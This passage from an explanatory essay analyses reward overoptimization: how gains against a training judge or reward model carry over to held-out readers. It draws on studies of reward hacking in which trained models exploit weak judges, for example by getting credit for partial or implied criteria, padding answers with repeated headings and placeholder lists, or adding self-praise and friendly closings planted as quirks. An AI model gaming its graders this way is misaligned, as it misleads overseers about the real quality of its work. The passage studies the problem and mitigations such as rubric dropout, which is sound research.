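This happens because no text can score above 1 without some error. Above 1, raising the threshold by a given amount eliminates the same fraction of texts at every level of quality, so the mix of good and mediocre texts among those that remain stops changing and only the error grows.

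### Rare, large quirks

The shape of the distributions matters most at the extremes. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. Individual wealth is heavy-tailed, so a group of people with an enormous total fortune probably contains one billionaire, whereas a group with an enormous total height simply has many people in it.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, apply this idea to imperfect rewards. They prove that if the error is independent of the true value and has a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than the true value's, then selecting for ever higher rewards eventually brings the average true value back to where it started. This happens because an extreme reward almost always comes from an extreme error in an otherwise ordinary text. B's gain therefore rises at first and then shrinks back to zero,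 even though the quirk does B no harm. If the error's tail is instead light enough and the true value has no upper limit, B's gain grows without limit.

A high correlation on ordinary texts gives little protection against heavy-tailed errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when errors follow a power law (a common heavy-tailed distribution), selecting more strictly than roughly the top 14%, or about best-of-7, may be counterproductive even if the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99. In the normal model, best-of-1,000 would be safe at the same correlation.

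KL divergence may not reveal a falling share either. Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards are heavy-tailed, a writer can get an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to its starting distribution. It only has to produce extremely high-scoring texts slightly more often than before. Measured by KL divergence, the optimization would look mild even if almost none of the gain carried over to other readers.

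Heavy tails can also raise the share. If the information has the heavier tail, the highest scores come from exceptionally informative texts. For example, a search might occasionally find a rule that solves a whole class of problems, which would help both readers far more than any quirk helps A. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that in this heavier-tail case, the correlation between measure and goal among the top candidates approaches 1.

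A simpler example shows how a single quirk can take over. Suppose that the information has a variance of 1, and that one text in a thousand happens to contain a phrase worth 20 points to A and nothing to B. There are no other quirks. The expected gains under best-of-n are:

| Candidates | A's gain | B's gain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.70 | 1.52 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 4.16 | 2.27 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 13.99 | 1.37 | 0.10 |
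| 10,000 | 21.48 | 1.50 | 0.07 |
| 100,000 | 22.49 | 2.51 | 0.11 |

With a hundred candidates, usually none contains the phrase, and A picks the most informative text. With a thousand, often exactly one contains it, and A picks that text whether or not it is informative. With a hundred thousand, about a hundred contain it, and A picks the most informative of those. B's gain therefore falls and then recovers as the number of candidates grows, and someone who tested only up to a thousand would see only the fall.

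It is uncertain how heavy the tails are in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found little sign of heavy tails. When one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, the scores looked roughly normally distributed. A direct search for high-scoring strings also found no extreme rewards, although it covered only a tiny part of the possible strings. A reader measured by success rate can't have an unlimited tail, because success rates can't exceed 100%.

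Yet Gao and colleagues found that true quality fell under optimization against reward models. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because errors depend on quality. In their example, the true value is normal with variance 1, and only texts within one standard deviation of average have an error, which is normally distributed. The error averages zero at every level of quality and has no heavy tails.

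Under strong selection, nearly all the winners come from that middle range, because only those texts have errors that can raise their scores. The paper gives the limit of the true value as 0, but working through the example gives 1, since texts at the top of the range need the smallest errors to win. Either way, B's gain stops growing, whereas it would have kept growing if the errors were independent.

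### Texts unlike those the readers agreed on

A slope fitted to ordinary texts describes how the readers' responses relate on those texts. Optimization searches for unusual texts, where the relation may be different.

Suppose B's score rises in step with A's across the lower 95% of candidates, from 0 to 0.95, and then drops steadily to 0 across the top 5%. A sample of 20 random texts would include about one from the range where the readers disagree. If best-of-n selects the text A scores highest, B's average score for that text is 0.48 with one candidate, peaks at 0.72 with six, returns to 0.48 at about 30, and falls to 0.19 at a hundred. It falls because the selected text almost always comes from the top 5% when n is large.

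*Correlated Proxies* (2024) contains a result that limits how bad this can get. Let $r$ be the correlation between the readers' scores on the starting distribution of texts, and $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ their standard deviations there. For positive $r$, the result implies

$$\frac{G_B}{\sigma_B} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{G_A}{\sigma_A} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\chi^2$, like KL divergence, measures how far the texts have moved from that distribution. For best-of-n it is $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$. If A's scores are normal and $r$ is 0.5, the formula guarantees B some gain for up to five candidates and nothing from the sixth onward. With $r$ at 0.9, the guarantee runs out before 60. B may well keep gaining after that, since the formula covers the worst case, but the correlation alone no longer ensures it.

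Yu and colleagues found evidence that unusual texts cause real declines. A small Llama model wrote up to 512 answers to each school mathematics problem, and a reward model chose among them. As the number of answers grew, the accuracy of the chosen ones peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5%. The researchers then trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. They subtracted the network's prediction error from the reward model's score, which penalized answers unlike those the network was trained on. With this penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%.

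On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks that the network had not trained on, the penalty cut the drop from 15.6 points to 7.5. But the penalty also worked without the reward model, since selecting the most typical mathematics answers gave 80.3% at 512 candidates. Typical answers may be more likely to be right, so avoiding unreliable reward scores might explain only part of the improvement.

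Wen and colleagues also found a sign that agreement matters most on texts of the quality a search reaches. For best-of-n, the most predictive accuracy tests compared middling answers with poor ones. For reinforcement learning, which optimized harder, the most predictive tests compared very good answers with middling ones. A forecast for a long search should therefore be based partly on texts that an earlier search has already improved.

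The relation between the two readers' scores also determines which shapes B's curve can take. Imagine plotting B's average score against A's percentile. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, connect the slopes at the two ends of this plot to the result of best-of-n:

- If the plot rises at both ends, B keeps gaining.
- If it rises at the bottom and falls at the top, B's gain peaks and then declines.
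- If it falls at the bottom and rises at the top, B loses first and gains later.
- If it falls at both ends, B loses from the start.

This classification holds if the plot changes direction at most once. Khalaf and colleagues' theorem omits that condition, but the example of the 20-point phrase shows why it is necessary. B's average score rises with A's until the texts with the phrase begin. The lowest-ranked of those texts are the least informative, so B's score drops far below average there and then rises again, making B's gain change direction twice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang saw a similar rise, fall and second rise in numerical calculations with a log-normal error, though they caution that the calculations may be unreliable.

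### Quirks that harm other readers

Changes that suit quirks B doesn't have can make the share fall even if they have no effect on B, but if B does worse than it did with the original text, that is easier to explain if the changes harm it. Extra text can distract a reader or use up its space, and some wording may make a reader confident in the wrong answer.

Harm alone doesn't produce a peak. In the normal model, a quirk that helps A and hurts B only lowers the constant share. A peak appears when the benefit runs out and the harm continues. In the example where information levels off at 10 points, suppose that each step's quirks also cost B 0.2 points. B's gain is now

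$$G_B = 10(1-e^{-k/2}) - 0.2k.$$

The transferred gain peaks at 8.3 points between steps 6 and 7, declines to 6.0 by step 20 and reaches zero at step 50. The share is still 0.52 at the peak, so more than half of A's total gain has transferred when further optimization starts to reduce the transferred gain.

B can also end up worse off than at the start if the largest quirks occur in the least informative texts. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the goal averages 1 before selection and the error tends to be larger when the goal is small. As selection becomes stricter, the average goal falls toward its minimum of 0. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so a lighter tail isn't always safer when the error depends on the goal.

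Declines of this kind are common but not inevitable. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations in which the true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of experiments, and it explains the effect geometrically.

### Does the information come first?

The hypothesis that the share falls depends on the search finding information before quirks, but nothing guarantees this order. A search that keeps whatever raises A's score will tend to find the largest and easiest improvements first, whether or not they help other readers.

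The share need not fall as optimization increases. A search may find a format fix in the first round but take many more rounds to find better advice about the task itself. Format fixes accounted for most of DeepSeek's gain in Giummarra and colleagues' mathematics experiment.

Suppose that after $k$ steps a format fix has added $5(1-e^{-2k})$ points for A alone, while slower improvements in information have added $10(1-e^{-k/4})$ for both readers. The share starts near 0.20 and rises to 0.34 at step 1, 0.56 at step 4 and 0.65 at step 10. An experimenter who expected transfer to get worse might stop this search just as it began to help B. If A also gains 0.2 points per step from other quirks that B doesn't share, the share peaks at about 0.57 and falls to 0.43 by step 40. These curves are also invented, but the rise requires only a quick fix for one reader and a slower one for both.

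Gao and colleagues found a hint of this pattern in reward models. Early in reinforcement learning, the reward model's score had to rise more than it did with best-of-n to produce the same improvement in the trusted score. Later, the trusted score peaked higher with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. Their comparison doesn't show what the early gains consisted of, so formatting is only one possible explanation.

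The assumptions lead to these curves:

| Assumption | Held-out reader's gain | Transferable share |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly normal scores with a positive slope | Keeps rising | Constant |
| Information runs out while harmless private quirks continue | Rises to a plateau | Falls toward zero |
| Independent quirks with a much heavier tail than the information | Rises, then returns to zero | Falls toward zero |
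| Information with a much heavier tail than the quirks | Keeps rising | Rises toward one |
| One rare, large quirk of fixed size | Rises, falls and rises again | Falls, then partly recovers |
| Agreement on ordinary texts, with opposite preferences among A's favourites | Peaks, then falls and may become negative | Falls and may become negative |
| Information runs out while harmful quirks continue | Peaks, then falls and becomes negative | Falls and becomes negative |
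| A format fix for one reader comes before the information | Rises slowly at first relative to A's | Rises |

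## What do experiments with reward models show?

Researchers have measured these curves most closely for reward models, which can easily score huge numbers of answers. The *proxy score* is the score being optimized, and the *gold score* is a more trusted score used only to check it. The proxy score corresponds to the training reader and the gold score to the held-out reader, although the match is imperfect.

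### A large model in place of human judges

Gao and colleagues studied how much of an improvement in a reward model's score carries over to the people the model imitates. Collecting enough human ratings to track this as optimization increased would have cost too much, so they replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers labeled by which one the gold model scored higher. They then optimized answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

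The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, two formulas fit the average gold gain:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

For best-of-n, $\alpha$ is the rate at which the gold score first rises, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that rate drops. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They chose the reinforcement learning formula because it fit and extrapolated better than the alternatives they tried. This formula can't be right near the start, because its slope is infinite there.

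The curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy choosing among ten candidates picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored 0.48. Among a hundred candidates, it picked a sentence about a tornado (−0.34), and among 30,000, an answer about potholes (0.55). Measured from the first answer drawn, the share of the gain that carried over was 2.4, then 0.17 and 0.94. A transfer curve based on a few tasks could therefore have almost any shape.

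### Reading the formulas as shares

Suppose the proxy score rises in proportion to $d$, so that the training reader's gain is $cd$. For best-of-n, the transferable share and the marginal share are then

$$s = \frac{\alpha - \beta d}{c}, \qquad m = \frac{\alpha - 2\beta d}{c}.$$

The share and the marginal share both fall linearly with $d$, the marginal share twice as fast. The gold score peaks when the marginal share reaches zero, at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. At that point the share is $\alpha/2c$, half its starting value. The gold gain returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large.

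With the invented values $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.2$ and $c = 1$, the formulas give:

| Candidates | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Share | Marginal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.76 | 0.31 | −0.17 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.65 | 0.23 | −0.35 |

Gold gain peaks at about 150 candidates and is only about 5% lower at 1,000. The share of the gain that carries over falls more, by a quarter between 100 and 1,000 candidates.

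In reinforcement learning, the same assumption gives

$$s = \frac{\alpha - \beta \log d}{c}, \qquad m = s - \frac{\beta}{c}.$$

Here the share drops by a fixed amount each time $d$ doubles, and the marginal share stays a fixed distance below it. The gold score peaks when the share falls to $\beta/c$. The rule of one half doesn't apply because the share has no finite starting value under this formula.

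The share depends on the units of the two scores, so a share of 0.42 doesn't mean that 42% of the improvement is real. Dividing the share by its starting value cancels the units.

In the normal model of the previous section, $\beta$ would be close to zero and the share would be almost constant. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between $c$ and $\alpha$ to regressional Goodhart, and $\beta$ mostly to extremal Goodhart. If they are right, noise determines the initial share, and unfamiliar answers are the main reason it falls.

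### Where the proxy score is not proportional

The proxy scores were only roughly proportional to $d$. For best-of-n, they curved slightly downward, and a straight line fit them poorly. The gold formula with a much smaller $\beta$ fit better, but it predicted scores that were too low at high KL divergence, where growth looked roughly linear again. Gao and colleagues did not find a formula for the proxy scores that satisfied them.

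This changes the rule of one half a little. If the proxy gain is $d(a - bd)$, the share at the gold peak is

$$\frac{s(0)}{2 - \kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{b/a}{\beta/\alpha}.$$

If the proxy curve bends a fifth as sharply as the gold curve, relative to their starting slopes, the share at the peak is 56% of its starting value instead of 50%. The peak does not move, because it depends only on the gold curve.

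*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early account of training an AI assistant this way, also found that reward grew roughly in proportion to $d$. In general, we should expect near-proportionality at first, because a small change to the writer's distribution changes the average reward in proportion to the size of the change, but changes the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size. Reward therefore grows with the square root of the divergence for as long as the change stays small.

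Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, studied this early stretch with human ratings as the gold standard. They took collections of summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated, and gradually gave more weight to the items a proxy scored highly. No model wrote anything new. They prove that the human gain near the start is approximately $Ad + Bd^2$, the same shape as the best-of-n formula, with

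$$A = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\mathrm{Cov}(J, r)}{\sigma_r},$$

where $J$ is the human rating, $r$ the proxy score and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. Applied to the proxy's own score, the formula gives a slope of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_r$. Dividing one by the other gives a starting share of $\mathrm{Cov}(J,r)/\mathrm{Var}(r)$, which is the slope that the previous section proposed estimating from ordinary candidates. That forecast is therefore right at the start of a gradual reweighting even when the scores aren't normally distributed.

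The second term is needed to show how the gain begins to bend. Choi and colleagues estimated both terms from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the rest. At a KL divergence of 0.10, including the second term reduced the prediction error by 8% to 44%, depending on the dataset. But this is very mild optimization, since choosing the better of two candidates already gives a divergence of 0.19. A negative $B$ means the gain is slowing down, but doesn't establish that it will peak.

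### Larger judges, more data and stronger writers

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, more of the gain carried over when the proxy was larger. In reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fit proxies of every size, and only $\beta$ changed, decreasing with proxy size. If $c$ is also the same for every size, the share of the gain that carries over falls more slowly with $d$ for a larger proxy.

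More training data also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely did better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times made no difference. There was weak evidence that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons would stand up to optimization equally well, whatever their size. In later work by Wen and colleagues, however, similarly accurate reward models had very different outcomes, which counts against relying on that evidence.

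Optimization raised the gold score less for a writer with 6 billion parameters than for one with 1.2 billion, presumably because the larger writer's answers were better to begin with. Yet the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. When the gap is the same, a smaller gold gain means that a lower share of the proxy gain carries over. For example, with a gap of 1.0, the share is 0.50 for a gold gain of 1.0 and 0.33 for a gold gain of 0.5. A stronger writer can therefore have a lower share even if it exploits the judge no more than a weaker one does.

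Penalizing KL divergence during reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so a smaller share of the gain carried over. The penalty affected the gold score much as stopping early did. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

Another option is to retrain the proxy on fresh labels during the optimization. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the optimization into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score, if the coefficients stay the same in each round and the distances add up. Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that later work also found diminishing improvements from repeated retraining. Fresh labels reduce only the loss from $\beta$, so the discount for ordinary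 noise remains.

### A similar curve without a reward model

Some training methods skip the reward model and train the writing model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three of these methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven strengths of the constraint that keeps a model near its starting point. They used GPT-4 to measure how often the new summaries beat the dataset's reference summaries.

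Win rates generally rose and then fell as the models moved further from where they started. With loose constraints, the models often performed best after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest models declined almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fit them about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so we can't tell from these data whether the decline is linear or logarithmic in $d$.

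They don't give a transferable share either, because no separate judge scored the summaries during training. An implied reward can be calculated from the trained model's probabilities, but with DPO and SLiC its accuracy had little or no relation to the win rate. The study is therefore evidence only about the held-out reader's curve. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a recent example with both curves, a gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined while the proxy score rose to 72%.

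### How the amount of data limits the gain

Aouad and colleagues asked how far optimization can go before the judge has nothing more to contribute. In their model, the gold scores of possible answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. A dataset records which answer is better in each of $M$ pairs, and any given answer is suitable for a new question with probability $p$. If the writer may move at most $K$ nats from its starting distribution, its expected gold gain $\Delta$ satisfies

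$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof sets two separate limits. First, a writer that knows nothing about the scores gives an average answer, and moving $K$ nats away from that behaviour can raise the average of a normally distributed score by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The second limit comes from the data, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the question, and the data contain no information about the quality of any other answer. Even a writer that knew the exact scores of those answers could do no better than pick the best one, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number.

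A gain of this order can be achieved by comparing every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, which takes about $M$ comparisons. This ranks all the answers, so the writer can pick the best suitable one. For large budgets, the gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the upper limit. The gain grows at the same rate when the labels are noisy.

They tested how the gain depends on data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 questions. For each proxy, they drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions and recorded the peak average gold gain across all numbers of candidates. A curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks when the labels were exact, and about 95% to 96% when noise changed about a third of the labels.

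The fit is good, but it is only weak evidence for the square root. For the smallest proxy with exact labels, $R^2$ was 0.992 with the square root of $\log M$ and 0.990 with $\log M$ itself, and each curve had only ten points. The datasets grew by adding questions, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest covered only two questions. Some of the improvement with larger datasets may therefore have come from a greater variety of questions.

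The theorem's upper limit on the gain grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. If $p$ is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by about 40%. Doubling the limit requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power, from 600 to more than 100 billion.

The theorem also implies that the gold curve flattens when $K$ is around $\log(pM)$, but this is only a loose guide to how many candidates to draw. With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 1$, the upper limit stops growing at 13.3 nats, and the gain from the ranked answers stops at about 6.7 nats. For best-of-n, these values correspond to about 1.6 million and 2,100 candidates. The experiment measured the height of the peaks and didn't test this prediction of where they occur.

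The theorem also predicts only flattening. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of the gold score from the data, so its average score for the chosen answers equals their average gold score. The two curves therefore flatten together, and the share stays at 1. The share can fall only if the proxy is overconfident about answers it has little information on. If the gain measured by such a proxy kept rising in proportion to $d$ after the gold gain had flattened, the share would fall as $1/d$.

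### From a judge and its teacher to two separate readers

In these synthetic experiments, the proxy learned from the gold model's own labels, so more labels or a larger proxy can bring the two closer together. Two language models from different companies usually have no such relationship, and making one larger won't necessarily make it react to prompts more like the other. A limit roughly like the one from Aouad and colleagues still applies, since a search can't improve a text for a second reader beyond what the first reader's responses reveal about the second. But nobody can count that information as they can count comparisons.

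Reward models trained on separate data come closer to this situation. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* split its human comparisons into two halves and trained reward models on each. It then optimized a language model against a reward model from one half and scored the answers with reward models from the other. The scores agreed closely early in training, but later the held-out reward models gave increasingly lower scores. This happened in every run, although larger reward models were more robust. The widening gap implies that the share of the gain that carried over fell as optimization continued.

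*Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) did the same with best-of-n. Judges A and B were trained on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons, and A chose among up to 256 answers. The gap between the two scores grew steadily. A growing gap alone is weaker evidence, because in the normal model the gap grows even though the share of the gain that carries over stays constant. The point where the judges separate also depends on the data. In a similar test in *Dataset Featurization* (2025), two judges trained on conversations with an AI assistant diverged only slightly, and only with many candidates. Two judges trained on SHP, a collection of answers from online forums, clearly diverged from about four candidates onward.

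Even these judges learned from the same kind of human labels, so they could share mistakes. Go and colleagues also built judges that combine a language model's ratings on 13 qualities, such as relevance and readability. The scores from two such judges stayed much closer together than those from ordinary judges, but the same language model supplied the ratings for both, so any quirk in it would raise both scores. Gao and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own setup, where the gold model and the proxies are all reward models built on the same architecture. People's judgments might diverge from the proxy's scores earlier in optimization than the gold model's scores did.

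Unlike most readers, a reward model also scores a text without having to use it. It can give a high score to a useless answer about a tornado. If a prompt helps Flash Lite solve more chess puzzles on new tests, the extra solutions are correct, even if the prompt works through a quirk of that model. Such a quirk need not hurt other readers, so their gains may level off instead of declining. The training reader's success rate also has an upper limit, unlike a proxy score that keeps growing with $d$. The curves from reward models are therefore a better guide to answers written for a judge than to prompts or notes that a model has to act on.

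## What happens when a model is trained for hundreds of steps against one AI judge?

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains a model on questions that have no single right answer, such as requests for medical advice. Each question comes with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "Lists at least three symptoms." The model writes several answers, and an AI judge decides which criteria each answer meets. Let $s_k$ be 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w_k$ be the criterion's weight. The reward is then

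$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Each training step makes the answers that the judge scores above the average for their question more likely, and the others less likely. After a few hundred steps, the model writes what this judge scores highly.

Researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. They can give every checkpoint the same test questions and have a second judge grade the answers with the same rubric. Both judges' gains are then fractions of the items on that rubric, so the share of the gain that carries over doesn't depend on arbitrary units, as it does with reward models. The two judges can also come from different companies, so that neither learned from the other's labels. These runs come closest to measuring how that share changes as training continues, although the judges, like reward models, only score the answers.

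### A weak judge and a strong judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical questions and separately on science questions, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The held-out readers were a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed with it on 92% of the criteria in each subject.

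With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising until the last checkpoint or the one before it, but the panel's score stopped improving about halfway through training. With the strong judge, the reward and the panel's score rose together. The researchers also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians, which GPT-4.1 graded. The table gives gains over the untrained model in points out of 100.

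| Step | Panel, medicine (weak judge) | Panel, science (weak judge) | HealthBench (weak judge) | HealthBench (strong judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 8.6 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| 150 | 11.2 | 3.7 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| 200 | 11.9 | 5.1 | 7.8 | 8.9 |
| 250 | 13.3 | 5.5 | 7.6 | 9.3 |
| 350 | 13.4 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 10.5 |
| 450 | 11.4 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 10.2 |

In medicine, the panel's score had made almost two-thirds of its best gain by step 100. From step 250 to step 450, the panel's score fell by about 2 points while the weak judge's score kept rising, so the share of the weak judge's further gain that carried over to the panel was around zero or slightly negative. The panel graded only 300 answers per checkpoint, so a change of a point or two could be noise.

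On HealthBench, the model trained with a weak judge and the one trained with a strong judge had improved equally after 50 steps. By step 450, the weak-judge model's gain was only about 60% as large as the other's. Its score had peaked at step 200 and then declined. Mahmoud and colleagues report that it lost 25% of its gain from that peak, but their scores work out to 19%. The strong-judge model lost almost nothing after its peak.

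The same starting model and questions produced further gains with a better judge, so the model trained against the weak judge still had room to improve when it stopped improving. This fits the hypothesis that early gains carry over and later ones increasingly don't. However, the researchers trained each combination only once, so they can't say how much the curves would vary between runs.

### How much of the new credit do other judges accept?

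The same study measures what the model learns between one checkpoint and the next. Every 25 steps, the researchers list the criteria that the training judge credits now but didn't credit at the previous checkpoint. The *exploitation rate* is the fraction of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel judges reject:

$$E(t) = \frac{\sum w\,N(t)\,J(t)}{\sum w\,N(t)}.$$

The sums run over all criteria for all test questions. $N$ is 1 for a newly credited criterion and $J$ is 1 for a criterion that the whole panel rejects.

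| Training judge | Subject | Exploitation rate | One minus the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | Rises from 39% to 65% | Falls from 0.61 to 0.35 |
| Weak | Science | Rises from 63% to 75% | Falls from 0.37 to 0.25 |
| Strong | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend | 0.79–0.85 |
| Strong | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend | 0.72–0.81 |

Using larger models did not reduce exploitation of the weak judge's errors. When the researchers repeated the medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the panel gave them higher scores, but the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

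The last column can serve as a rough upper bound on the marginal share. It counts a criterion as sound if even one panel judge accepts it, whereas the panel's score requires all three. It also includes criteria the panel had already credited at the previous checkpoint, which add nothing to the panel's gain.

Answers change between checkpoints, so a model gains credit on some criteria and loses it on others. The exploitation rate counts only the new credit, so the bound holds only if the panel had accepted at least as large a share of the lost credit as it accepts of the new. Suppose the training judge gives 100 points of new credit and withdraws 90, for a net gain of 10, and the panel accepts 35 of the new points. If the panel had accepted 40 of the lost points, its score falls by 5 and the marginal share is −0.5. If it had accepted only 20 of them, its score rises by 15 and the marginal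 share is 1.5, far above the bound of 0.35.

Treating the column as an upper bound therefore assumes that the lost credit was at least as sound as the new credit, and that the panel didn't start accepting other criteria that the training judge had credited all along. The late medical results are consistent with this, since the bound there was about 0.35 and the panel's score was flat or falling.

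The weak judge's mistakes were fairly ordinary. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the judge gave credit that the whole panel rejected. In 36% of them, the judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole, such as one item out of two. In another 35%, it credited something that the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a general mention of the topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

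Other judges may therefore share many of these errors. A second judge that checked answers no more thoroughly than GPT-4o-mini might have accepted the same ones, and the panel may have caught the errors because its members checked more thoroughly, not just because they were different models.

### A steeper decline, and a way to soften it

*Rubric Dropout* used the same weak judge to train a newer model, Qwen3-8B. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a more expensive judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded its answers to questions from other datasets. On the hard portion of HealthBench, Claude's score peaked around step 240 while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising. This is the medical gold score mentioned earlier. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, Claude's score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and then fell by 21.5 points over the next 400 steps. By then, every science answer ran to the length limit,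 and much of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists.

The marginal share was thus negative for most of both runs. The gap between the two judges' scores also grew, from 29 to 44 points on the medical questions, but the researchers warn against interpreting its size because one judge may be stricter than the other. They rely instead on one score falling as the other rose, which a constant difference in strictness can't cause.

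Calculating the share from gains removes a constant difference, but it can't correct for a judge's bias that changes as the answers change. For example, if Claude penalizes length more than human readers would, part of the measured decline would come from that extra penalty.

As a remedy, the researchers randomly remove about 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria before calculating the reward. They draw a new selection at every step but use the same one for all answers to a question, so the answers remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time.

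Let $f$ be the fraction of criteria dropped, and let $\delta_k$ be the difference between an answer's verdict on criterion $k$ and the average verdict for that question's answers. If each criterion drops out independently, an answer's average advantage shrinks by the same factor, $1-f$, as every other answer's. The variance added to it is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2.$$

Suppose two answers each beat the average by 4 points, one through a single criterion and the other through 1 point on each of four criteria. When half the criteria are dropped at random, both still beat the average by 2 points on average. The standard deviation is 2 points for the first answer and 1 point for the second, so the broadly better answer gets a steadier reward. The researchers offer this as motivation for dropping criteria and don't claim to have shown that the method works this way.

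| Criteria dropped | HealthBench-Hard peak | HealthBench-Hard, steps 400–600 | ResearchQA peak | ResearchQA, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria changed the peaks only slightly and mainly reduced the later decline. Even with half of them dropped, the ResearchQA score fell 16.4 points from its peak, to about 53%. Stopping the ordinary run near step 200 would have given a better model than continuing to step 600 while dropping criteria.

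Near-duplicate criteria can weaken dropout, because a trick still earns its reward if one copy remains. Dropping similar criteria together raised Claude's scores late in training by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, depending on the model and subject, but these gains are no larger than the variation between identical runs. For a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, two runs with 50% dropout averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for the one ordinary run, so dropout's improvement there could be chance. The 7-point improvement on ResearchQA is more convincing, though it comes from single runs.

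### Planting a quirk in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which quirks a judge has, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added one in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B with a reward equal to the judge's normal score, between 0 and 1, plus a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature. The features were certain words, friendly closing phrases, self-praise, and a fixed three-part format.

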